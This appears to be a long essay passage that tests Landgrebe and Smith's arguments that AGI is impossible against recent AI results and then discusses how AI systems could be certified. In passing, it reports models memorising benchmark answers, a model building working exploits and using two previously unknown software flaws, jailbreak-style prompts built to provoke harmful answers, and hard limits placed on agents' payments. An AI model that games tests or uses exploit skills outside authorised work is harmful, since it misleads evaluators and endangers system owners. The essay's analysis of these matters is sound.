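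Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem has three restrictions. One is that it guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. They are right about this, and the network might also be too large to build. A method that divides each of d inputs into ten intervals and treats every combination separately needs 10^d pieces, which is far too many for an image with hundreds of pixels.

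Landgrebe and Smith next argue that the theorem covers only bounded ranges of inputs, whereas natural systems move into new ranges. The x² network, for example, continues along its last straight segment beyond x = 1, so at x = 100 it gives about 189 instead of 10,000. But a machine's inputs do have bounds, because a camera, like a human eye, can register only a limited range of light. In practice, training covers only part of that range, which is again the problem of distribution shift.

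They also argue that the theorem requires a stable function to approximate, and that non-ergodic processes may not provide one. But a stable function can take the history of the process as its input. In the non-ergodic example where one of two coins is picked once and then flipped repeatedly, a single fixed formula gives the best prediction after any sequence of flips.

Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, objects that universal approximation is a result at the wrong level of abstraction, because present networks are static and cannot reorganise themselves. A fixed mechanism with memory can still behave very flexibly. A laptop's circuits, for example, do not change when it switches from chess to spreadsheets. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that an idealised network feeding its output back into itself can compute anything a Turing machine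 can. Real networks have limited precision and memory, so they only approximate this ideal.

Universal approximation therefore leaves open whether a network can learn what it can represent. Guerzhoy finds that many arguments against language models are about this question, even when they seem to be about something else. Yann LeCun, for instance, has argued that intelligence needs a model of how the world works. A large enough network could presumably represent such a model, so Guerzhoy takes LeCun to doubt that a network can learn one from text alone.

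### Simulating a brain from physics

The Church–Turing thesis of 1936 holds that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person could work out by following step-by-step instructions. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a much stronger principle about nature, now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. A Turing machine cannot do this for quantum systems in Deutsch's strict sense, so he described a universal quantum computer that could.

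The argument for AGI is short. The brain is a finite physical system. In quantum mechanics, the state of an isolated system changes over a time t according to

U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ)

H, the Hamiltonian, describes the energies and interactions in the system, and ħ is a constant of nature. If the principle is true, a quantum computer can simulate this change, so it can simulate a brain. A classical computer can also approximate the change as closely as desired. Landgrebe and Smith accept that quantum computers can run some algorithms faster but cannot compute any function that classical computers can't.

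Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. They are right, so the argument cannot prove that AGI is possible. They add that physics has only very incomplete models of nature outside artificial or idealised settings. But the lack of a model is not evidence that no computer could run one. Penrose saw that a real counterexample would have to be a physical process that no computer can simulate, and nobody has found one in the brain.

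Their main objection is that a simulation needs the Hamiltonian and starting state of the brain's roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. Nobody could obtain all this. An ordinary computer would need 2 to the power of 10²⁶ numbers to store a general quantum state of that many particles, even if each had only two possible states. Measurement also disturbs quantum systems, and physicists proved in 1982 that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. These obstacles are stronger than the limits on measuring the weather, and they rule out any plan to make an exact particle-by-particle copy of a living brain.

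But a mind probably doesn't depend on that much detail. An MRI scanner disturbs the quantum states of many atomic nuclei in a person's head, and the person comes out with the same memories and abilities. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that delicate quantum states in the brain would break down within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, far too quickly to affect neurons, which work on a scale of thousandths of a second. A much coarser description may therefore be enough, though nobody knows how coarse. Engineers may also be able to build an AGI without starting from any particular brain.

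Landgrebe and Smith's remaining objection, that simulating one brain would not predict an open environment, applies equally to the brain itself.

They are right that simulability in principle gives nobody a way to build an AGI. Mathematicians know that a perfect chess strategy exists and that a long enough computation would find it, but nobody has come close to completing that computation. (Chess programs beat every human player without a perfect strategy.) Likewise, if the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle is true, some program behaves as a human brain does, but the principle gives no practical way to find that program.

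Even so, if a program that behaves like a brain exists, no proof like the halting proof can rule out AGI. Landgrebe and Smith accept that a brain might be simulable in principle, yet they also state in their 2026 article that processes which cannot be mathematically modelled "are not computable". If "cannot be modelled" means that people can't find a model, this doesn't follow, because a program can exist even if nobody can find it. On that reading, their case depends on what people can discover, which none of these theorems limits.

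## What have machines done that the arguments said they could not?

If the case against AGI depends on what people can discover, then what they have already built is evidence. Since 2019, Landgrebe and Smith have made several checkable claims about machines.

| Date | Claim | Record in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Machines cannot hold open-ended conversations, and most people will quickly sense that something is wrong | False for written conversation |
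| 2022 | Machines will not master human language | False if mastery means using written language about as well as people do |
| 2022 | No machine will match a crow's general cognitive performance | Still true of robots; false of abstract reasoning |
| 2024 | Language models can respond only to prompts about what is in their training data | False, unless "what is in the data" covers anything a model can work out from it |
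| October 2026 | Machines will fail on tests that are new and constantly renewed | They do worse on new material, but they don't generally fail |

Some of these claims could be false even if the impossibility argument is sound, since not all of them follow strictly from it. But Landgrebe and Smith presented them as its consequences, so the claims' accuracy matters in deciding how far to trust the argument.

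### Conversation

In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith divided what dialogue systems do into answering questions, completing tasks such as bookings, and social chat. They expected useful progress on the first two, and forecast that such systems would one day satisfy a double-digit percentage of customers' requests. That forecast was right. In February 2024 the payments company Klarna reported that its assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, though the company later started hiring people again because quality had suffered.

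Landgrebe and Smith thought that social chat would require an AGI. The chatbots of the time gave bland answers and became less coherent as a conversation went on. Landgrebe and Smith also ruled out improving chatbots by reinforcement learning, which trains a system to get a higher score, because nobody can score a conversation automatically the way they can a game of Go.

Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found a way round this in 2022. They asked people which of two answers they preferred, and trained a second network to give each answer a score r so that

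P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

matched people's choices. They then trained the language model to write answers with high scores. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters that they had trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Nobody had to define a good conversation, because the second network learned a rough standard from the comparisons.

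Controlled Turing tests bear on the claim that people would notice they were talking to a machine. In the usual version, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and then decides which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) ran five-minute tests with 284 participants. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a shy young person who knew internet culture well, judges took it for the human 73% of the time. Without those instructions, the figure was 36%. For ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, it was 23%, which shows that the judges could spot a weak machine.

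A five-minute test is long enough to check Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that most people would "rapidly sense" that a machine was not normal. It is still short, however, and they had also said that passing the test as Turing described it is not a useful criterion for AGI.

The conversations are also useful. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues (2025) estimated that about 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week by July 2025, mostly for practical advice, information and help with writing. In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith held that a chatbot cannot sustain a conversation that meets a person's more demanding psychological needs. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in a trial with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Among those with depression who used a chatbot designed for therapy, symptoms fell by about half on average,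 much more than among people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the messages for safety, and the trial didn't test whether the chatbot was as good as a human therapist.

Landgrebe and Smith's 2019 reasoning implies that a machine that can manage social chat must be an AGI. It is more plausible that open-ended conversation requires less than they supposed.

The claim about mastering language has had a similar history. In August 2022 Smith said in a University at Buffalo press release, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), that GPT-3's convincing outputs came mixed with embarrassing errors and so began to look like "clever parlor tricks". This was a fair description of GPT-3. By October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith accepted that language models write mostly correct syntax, but cited Elliot Murphy and colleagues (2025), who argue that ChatGPT does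 not represent some basic principles of linguistic structure. Their argument, even if right, concerns how a model produces sentences. Someone can write good English without being able to state its grammar, and a machine might write it without having the grammar that linguists attribute to people.

### The case against benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which lets people compare models. Landgrebe and Smith argue in a 2026 article that high scores are weak evidence of general ability. Some of the questions may be in a model's training data, a problem called benchmark contamination. Developers may also tune their models to a particular test. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes the general problem that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

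Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model has to change a program so that it passes tests the model has not seen. Scores had reached 80.9% when OpenAI stopped reporting them in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests, for example, required a specific function name that the description never mentioned.

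OpenAI also found contamination in every leading model it tested. Given a small hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix a human programmer had written for one of the problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem and its solution from the problem's identification number alone.

Tests that reject correct programs lower a model's score, and contamination raises it. The faulty tests affected about 82 problems, so a model that solved everything else and none of these would score about 84%. A score close to that limit could mean that a model is very good, that it remembers answers, or both. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which suggests that it remembered at least some of the answers.

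Landgrebe and Smith contrast these scores with results on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set released in 2025. Scale Labs, part of the company that made the set, reported that the best models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored 23.3% and 23.1%. Those scores come from the set's public part, although Landgrebe and Smith describe the set as built from code that is not publicly available. On the private part, both models scored below 20%. Landgrebe and Smith rightly caution that some of the drop is due to harder tasks.

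The 23% figure was out of date when they cited it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public part rose to 80.3% within eight months. The audit also concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the set. This time, some of the faults made tasks too easy because the tests accepted incomplete solutions.

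Broken tasks can't account for the rise from 23.3% to 80.3%. Suppose 30 of every 100 tasks are broken and passing them is no evidence of ability. Even if all 30 were among the 80.3 passes, the other 50.3 would be on the 70 sound tasks, a success rate of about 72%. The best model at release passed 23.3 tasks in every 100, and even if all of those passes were on sound tasks, its success rate on them was only about 33%. Contamination could still explain part of the increase, but OpenAI had found it much rarer in this set than in the older one.

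Current scores vary widely with the conditions. In November 2026 Morph, a company that sells tools for AI programming, listed a best score of 61.5% on Scale's ranking, which runs every model with the same supporting software. The best score in a separate list, which draws on developers' own reports, was 89.9%, for Claude Opus 5.5. The two lists cover different models and use different software, so exaggeration alone does not explain the gap.

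Passing tests is also only part of good programming. Landgrebe and Smith complain that AI-written code ignores the design of the larger system, which raises maintenance costs and sometimes causes outages. Results from Senior SWE-Bench, which also judges code quality, support them. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reported that the best model in July 2026 solved 29.1% of tasks to the required standard. GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% when only basic correctness counted, but 15.9% when quality counted too. Developers have since released stronger models.

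For tests of knowledge, Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect contamination. They also criticise evaluations in which one model grades another, because the grading model tends to give higher scores to long or authoritative-sounding answers.

Some rankings use human judgements instead. On the website Chatbot Arena, people see two anonymous answers and choose the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. (Landgrebe and Smith discuss this study, but their reference list gives a paper by a different Singh.) Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten versions added about 100 points to a company's top score. If d is the difference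 in rating between two models, the probability that a user prefers the higher-rated one is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model rated 100 points above another is expected to win 64% of their matchups. A company could appear to have a clearly better model when it had only made more attempts, which is a good reason to distrust small differences in rank. But the ratings only compare models with each other, so they were never much evidence for or against AGI.

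Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that flawed benchmarks do not prove their thesis, because a bad test can't show that an ability is absent. Settling the question requires achievements that no model could have copied from its training data.

### New proofs

A proof that nobody has found cannot be in a model's training data. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentioned that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture states that if a network stays connected when any single link fails, it has a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice.

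OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced two results about prime numbers. Mathematicians knew that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this bound to 240, and GPT-6 Astra helped lower it to 186. The model also improved a term that had not changed for more than 80 years in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes.

In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, mentions. Bernhard Riemann had proposed it in 1859. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it implies a tight limit on how irregularly the primes can occur. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x, and li(x) is a standard estimate of that number, then for x ≥ 2,657

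|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln(x) / 8π

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate is guaranteed to be within about 1.1 million of the exact number.

Later that month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem in computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson described them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The problem compares two ways of combining the numbers in an n × n table:

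det(A) = Σ sgn(σ) · a(1,σ(1)) · a(2,σ(2)) · … · a(n,σ(n))

perm(A) = Σ a(1,σ(1)) · a(2,σ(2)) · … · a(n,σ(n))

Each sum runs over every way σ of choosing one number from each row and each column. The determinant, det, gives half the products a minus sign, and the permanent, perm, does not. Those signs allow a shortcut, so the determinant of a 30 × 30 table takes roughly 9,000 multiplications, while the best known exact method for the permanent takes billions. The new proofs show that no formula-like sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of n. Both companies supplied versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

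These results refute the claim that a language model can respond only to prompts about what is in its training data, if that means it cannot solve new problems. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that the models combined methods from existing papers, but mathematicians do this too. Landgrebe and Smith also argued in 2024 that nothing a machine produces is really creative, because people are responsible for the output, as they were for Cologne Cathedral. Perhaps people deserve the credit, but that does not change what the machine can do.

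A better reply is that mathematics has fixed rules and a program can check the answers. Smith said in the 2022 press release that machine learning can outperform people in confined settings where rules determine everything. He was probably thinking of games such as Go, and few people would have grouped the Riemann hypothesis with them. Still, proofs alone do not show how well machines cope in a world whose rules keep changing.

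### Forecasts and rewritten programs

Forecasting tests that directly, because nobody can leak the answer to a question about next month. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a contest, the Metaculus Cup, that is open to people and machines. No AI had won it until September 2026, when AI systems took the first two places, as Agence France-Presse reported the following month.

Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. Its scores for this are logarithmic. If the professionals give probability p to what later happens and the machines give it q, the professionals' lead on that question is

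100 · ln(p/q)

In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (December 2026) reported that the professionals led the machines by an average of 0.26 points on questions from May to August, a statistical tie. That lead corresponds to giving the actual outcome about 0.3% more probability than the machines did. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by about 20 points, which corresponds to about 22% more probability.

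Elections, wars and prices are clear examples of non-ergodic processes. Neither the machines nor the professionals predicted them well in absolute terms. But an AGI only has to cope with the human world about as well as people do, and on these questions the machines did. The questions covered events a few weeks or months away and had clear answers, so the results don't show that machines can make good judgements about vaguer or more distant matters.

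Software projects test whether machines can do longer work. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how he supervised Claude in moving Bun, a tool for running programs, from one programming language to another. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the job took 11 days. GitHub, which hosts software projects, rebuilt the program behind its AI assistant as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026), one engineer, supported by a team, did most of the directing. He estimated that the work would once have taken a whole team one or two years.

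The new versions didn't exist before, so the models could not have memorised them. But rewriting a program suits a machine unusually well, because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do, and engineers can run both and compare the results. An experienced person was also in charge of each project. Landgrebe and Smith say in a footnote that language models are very effective in software engineering if people review the output carefully, and both projects fit that description.

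### Games without instructions

In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith predicted that machines would fail tests that developers keep out of training, renew continually and protect against tuning. A test that came out seven months earlier fits much of this description.

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Players aren't told the rules or the goal and have to work out both by trial and error. Ordinary people could solve all the games. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026.

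In September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the ARC Prize Foundation's private ARC-AGI-3 games. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model's play with that of about 500 members of the public. In one set of runs, the model used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected that people would still need fewer moves even after machines could finish the games. The model kept notes in its own shorthand on where objects were, how they interacted and what it planned to do next.

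The model's score depended heavily on how it kept track of its earlier reasoning. The 99.9% score came from a setup that preserved this reasoning from one move to the next and condensed it when it grew too long. In the foundation's standard setup, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. By December the best standard score was 81.2%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Faisal. The higher score is legitimate, since a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly. But the foundation believes that an AGI should be able to manage with its own notes, and models still fall short of that standard.

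The scores are unlikely to come from training on the unpublished games, especially in the foundation's public competition, where entries must run without internet access. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that used a freely available model and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Nobody trained its parameters on the test games. For each game, it tried short series of moves and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the ideas it had ruled out. Developers can still practise on the published games, which share a style with the hidden ones, so the hidden games have new rules but are not entirely unfamiliar.

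ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is an AGI. The games are small, their rules never change, and each has a definite goal, unlike most of what people deal with. Landgrebe and Smith could say that these games are not the non-ergodic test they had in mind. But in these games, machines do discover rules in settings that are new to them. When Smith commented on open environments in 2022, he treated this as something that human brains do and machines don't.

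### New security flaws and long jobs

Other recent tests show that machines still do much worse on new problems. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 100% of the original set. OpenAI then built a second set from flaws that became known between June and August 2026, and the score fell to 39.0%. The newer flaws may be harder, but one would also expect a fall of this size if models do better on material that resembles their training data.

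The result only partly supports Landgrebe and Smith, because a system that scores 39% is far from unable to cope. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5% on the same set. While working on the set, GPT-6 Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

Long jobs are another weakness. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, two tests of extended work on a computer. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 18.1% on AutomationBench. Long jobs are hard partly because errors accumulate. If a machine gets each step right with probability p and can't repair its mistakes, it completes a job of n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it finishes a job of 20 steps 82% of the time, but one of 200 steps only 13% of the time. At 99.9%, it finishes the longer job 82% of the time. So a modest improvement in reliability, or in noticing mistakes, can make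 much longer jobs possible.

### Robots and crows

The claim about crows has held up best. In 2018 Auguste von Bayern and colleagues gave eight New Caledonian crows a box with food too far inside to reach with any single stick. The sticks were short tubes and rods that could fit together. Four crows joined two of them and pushed the food out, without any training in making such tools, and one later made tools from three and four pieces. A language model can easily suggest the same idea in words, but no robot comes close to the crow's range of physical competence. The crow judged the distances, handled the pieces with its beak and noticed when they did not fit, and it can also find food, avoid predators and raise its young in the same week.

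In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. A simulation leaves out much of what makes physical work difficult, such as worn parts, slippery objects and people who get in the way.

Machines built for a particular physical task can do much better. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported that an autonomous drone had won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots, on a course it had practised in simulation. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, or one failure in every 25 attempts. Racecourses and production lines are also far more predictable than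 a forest. Apart from driverless cars, few machines work unsupervised among people who have not been told how to behave around them.

Landgrebe and Smith's claim that machines will not match even a crow implies that a crow's abilities are a lower step on the way to a human's. Machines have not developed in that order. They can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for over a century, but they can't do what a crow does every day. Comparing machines with crows is therefore a poor way to predict which human abilities machines will match, though it is a good reminder that an AGI has to do more than think about symbols.

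Landgrebe and Smith attribute the gap to a lack of training data for practical know-how. The drone overcame this lack through practice, but whether practice can produce general physical competence is still unknown.

### What would count as a refutation

A single AGI would refute the claim that no machine will ever be one, but the claim can't be proved by any number of failed attempts. In practice, it is hard to agree on whether a given machine is an AGI, and the standard for deciding has changed.

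In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith argued that only an AGI could manage social chat. They wrote that showing a machine had AGI would require showing that it could discuss an open-ended range of topics without people making special efforts for it. When ChatGPT began to do roughly this, they replied in 2024 that it was a narrow AI with a very large repertoire. By 2026 they were describing language models as partial models of a complex system. Each description may be defensible, but together they allow any success to be classed as narrow or partial after the fact.

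In their 2026 article, Landgrebe and Smith name a type of test that they expect machines to fail, which is the closest they come to saying what would refute them. But they are also confident that developers will end up tuning their models to pass any test of reliability in a changing world. If they are right, nobody can run the test on which their prediction depends.

Forecasting contests come closest to the situation described in the arguments. Each season brings new questions about human affairs, and the answers don't exist yet when the machines respond. Tuning a system to do well in these contests would require making it better at forecasting, so Goodhart's law is much less of a problem here. A tie with professional forecasters is therefore strong evidence against the prediction as worded.

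François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, sees only two positions, The Decoder reports. Either AGI is possible, and a true AGI will eventually solve ARC-AGI-3 because ordinary people can, or AI is a tool for automation that will need human intervention for every new task. Landgrebe and Smith are close to the second position. Machines handled new tasks in the games without human intervention, so its defenders now need a narrower definition of a new task. Solving the games doesn't establish the first position either, since a machine could solve them without being an AGI.

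Some of Landgrebe and Smith's own examples would make better tests. In 2024 they wrote that nobody can engineer a machine that looks after young children in a playground or answers a heckler with a witty reply. Comedians could judge a machine's replies to hecklers today, in writing or on stage. A safer test than childcare would be whether a robot could work for a month in each of a hundred unfamiliar homes and make serious mistakes no more often than a hired helper would. Landgrebe and Smith have not said that a success of this kind would change their minds. If they did, and named the judges and the pass mark in advance, their argument would include a prediction that could clearly fail.

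### A worked update

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change a person's confidence in a barrier to AGI. In terms of odds,

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if there is a barrier) / P(result if there is none)

If someone starts with a 20% probability that a barrier exists, the odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. If a machine then does something that is ten times as likely without a barrier, the odds fall to 0.25 × 1/10 = 0.025, which is a probability of 0.025/1.025, or about 2%. If the result is only twice as likely without a barrier, the probability falls to about 11%.

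Now suppose the argument for the barrier rules out no observable result. Every result is then equally likely with or without the barrier, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that the barrier exists stays at 20% whatever machines do.

These numbers are only illustrations. The new proofs and the rewritten programs came from closely related models, so they are not independent evidence, and multiplying by ten for each would exaggerate their effect. Results can also raise the probability of a barrier. If the slow progress of household robots is 1.5 times as likely with a barrier as without one, it raises the 2% to between 3% and 4%.

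People also mean different things by a barrier. Suppose that 15 points of the initial 20% belong to a version on which machines should be unable to do original mathematics, and 5 points to a version that implies nothing about mathematics. If a machine produces a proof that is ten times less likely under the first version than under the other possibilities, the first version's weight falls from 15 to 1.5, while the second stays at 5 and the possibility of no barrier stays at 80. The probability of some barrier is then 6.5 out of a total of 86.5, or about 7.5%, and more than three-quarters of that belongs to the second version.

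Since 2019, the versions of the arguments that ruled out fluent conversation or new discoveries have lost most of their support. A version that rules out physical competence in unfamiliar places is still a serious possibility, and work on robots will test it. A version that rules out nothing observable can remain as probable as it was at the start, but it is compatible with machines doing every job that people do, so it gives no reason to expect that they won't.

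## Can a system that nobody can fully predict be certified as safe?

Machines that fall well short of AGI already drive cars and sort job applications, so someone has to decide which are safe enough to use. Certification is formal confirmation by a competent body that a system meets stated requirements under stated conditions of use. In *Certifiable AI* (2022), Landgrebe starts from the same premises as the book he wrote with Smith and argues that an AI system can be certified even though nobody can explain how its neural networks work.

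### Explanation and interpretation

In Landgrebe's strict sense, to explain a system is to know what causes each of its outputs, exactly or almost exactly, as Maxwell's equations explain electromagnetic fields with a handful of variables. He holds that nobody can do this for a network with millions or billions of parameters, because people can only follow models with very few variables. Researchers in "explainable AI" instead offer what he calls interpretation, which gives people a sense of what a model is doing, much as a sermon gives a congregation a shared sense of a biblical text.

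One of Landgrebe's examples is the heatmap, which marks the parts of a picture that contributed most to a network's classification. Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) used heatmaps to discover that a network recognised horses by a note printed on many of the horse pictures. When they put the note on a picture of a car, the network classified the car as a horse. This experiment identified a cause, though Landgrebe counts it as mere interpretation. It also exposed a fault that test pictures with the same notes would have hidden.

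He concludes that engineers should give up on explaining networks and instead treat AI as they treat aircraft, by writing down what the system has to do, building it from parts, testing it, and stating the conditions under which people may use it. He adds that nobody would be satisfied with a pacemaker whose workings someone had merely interpreted. His requirements for AI, loosely based on the software quality standard ISO 25010, include accurate behaviour, security, reliability and ease of maintenance.

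### A chatbot for an electricity company

Landgrebe's design is a chain of steps:

x → T₁ → T₂ → … → Tₙ → ŷ

Here x is the input, ŷ is the system's answer or action, and each T is a step. A step can be a neural network, a set of rules, a differential equation or a program that proves theorems. In a robot that joins two delicate parts, T₁ might locate the parts and T₂ might make the first movement. The steps that matter most for certification come last and use fixed logic and facts the engineers already know to be true.

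He illustrates this with a chatbot that handles customer requests for an electricity company. The early steps, which may be neural networks, translate each sentence into a logical formula. A theorem prover then checks whether the formula implies one of the requests on the company's list. Its rules treat "ask", "demand" and "solicit" as ways of requesting, and "withdrawal" and "annulment" as ways of revoking, so it can match many wordings to a request to revoke a contract. Finally, a rules engine, a program that applies if–then rules, carries out the request, or sends the sentence to a member of staff if there is no match.

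According to Landgrebe, the last two steps guarantee that the chatbot is deterministic, explainable and testable. Determinism, which means that the same input always gives the same output, is a weak guarantee. A trained network with fixed parameters can also be deterministic, and a deterministic system can repeat the same mistake every time. The company needs the chatbot to do what the customer asked, and Landgrebe adds that this requires the translations into logic to be correct.

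Suppose a customer writes "I never requested a contract revocation" and the network loses the word "never". The resulting formula is still well formed. The theorem prover correctly derives a request to revoke the contract, and the rules engine, also working correctly, cancels the contract.

If N is the number of sentences, e the share that the network mistranslates, and m the share of mistranslations that still match something on the list, then

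wrong actions = N · e · m

If the chatbot processes 100,000 sentences a month, mistranslates 2% of them, and half of those mistranslations produce a match, it takes 1,000 wrong actions a month. A better theorem prover would not reduce that number, because the prover only receives the formula. Landgrebe expects fixed rules in the earlier steps to keep the translations correct, but he doesn't say how often those rules would fail.

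The company could ask customers to confirm each request before the chatbot acts on it. If customers caught 95% of the errors, 50 wrong actions a month would remain. The company could also test the whole chain on real messages, but then its confidence would come from statistics about the network, and the logic at the end would add little. The logic does limit the damage, because although the chatbot may cancel the wrong contract, it can't do anything that isn't on the company's list.

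### Agents without a fixed specification

An AI agent receives a goal and chooses its own steps towards it. Nobody can write down in advance everything a programming agent or a personal assistant should do, so there is no complete list of requests for a theorem prover to match. Landgrebe accepts that fully learned systems are much more flexible than his hybrids, and says the choice depends on the requirements. An AGI would need that flexibility more than any other machine, so his scheme gives no way to certify that an AGI is competent across the whole range of human problems.

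Engineers can still certify limits on what an agent does, even if they can't fully predict its behavior. If an assistant pays its owner's bills, a short conventional program can block every payment over €200, and every payment to a new recipient, until the owner approves it. This rule is exact, and the program enforces it whatever payment the assistant attempts. A cap on the daily total would stop the assistant from making hundreds of small bad payments. But no short program can enforce a rule such as "do not mislead anyone", because that requires understanding the messages and the people reading them.

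Authorities could also certify agents the way they license pilots. Nobody can give a causal explanation of a pilot's brain, so authorities rely on exams, supervised hours, permission for particular types of aircraft and regular checks. An agent could likewise earn wider permissions gradually. The comparison breaks down because examiners assume a great deal about people. A pilot who can land in a strong crosswind will almost certainly recognise a closed runway. AI systems have less even abilities, so their exams would have to cover much more.

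### Looking inside networks

Research since 2022 has weakened Landgrebe's claim that networks cannot be explained. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found a pattern of internal activity that stood for Texas and led to the answer "Austin". When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This explains one answer causally, though not completely. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

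Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models in which almost all the connections had a weight of zero, which made the models easier to explain. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark, they could isolate a small circuit that did the job by itself, and the model failed without it. Such models take far more computing power to train than ordinary ones of similar ability.

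Other work uses partial explanations of models to change their behaviour. Christina Lu and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the internal activity of three language models that tracked how closely each model kept to its role as a helpful assistant. Limiting how far the activity could drift along that direction roughly halved the rate of harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them.

So people can explain some of what networks do, but Landgrebe is still right that nobody can explain a whole large model almost exactly. A safety case often depends on what the model will never do, and finding the circuit behind a correct answer doesn't rule out another circuit that produces a dangerous answer to some rare input. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) mention progress in linking concepts to groups of artificial neurons, but consider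 it some way from the understanding required for assurance, by which they mean well-founded confidence that serious failures will be rare.

Some engineers agree with Landgrebe that certifiers can do without explanations. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, propose treating a network that finds runways in camera images as a black box and certifying it only by its performance. A separate team would keep test images that the developers never see. Whether this is enough depends on how rare the failures have to be.

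### Three billion hours

Aviation authorities expect a failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and landing safely to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, testers need a run so long that a system failing at rate λ would have at most a 5% chance of surviving it:

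e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

Showing that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would need 340 years. A single failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours.

Bloomfield and Rushby use a looser standard and reach the same conclusion. After n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is about 50%. Meeting even this looser standard would take a billion hours of testing. The tests would also have to match the mix of conditions in real use, and somebody would have to judge each result correctly.

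Regulators can certify airliners because they have information besides test results. Engineers know how the critical parts work and can search the design for faults. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if this work gives 95% confidence that no faults remain, n hours of successful testing support a forecast of about 10n more hours without failure. So 10,000 hours of tests can justify 100,000 hours of flying in the first year, and the record from that year helps to justify the next.

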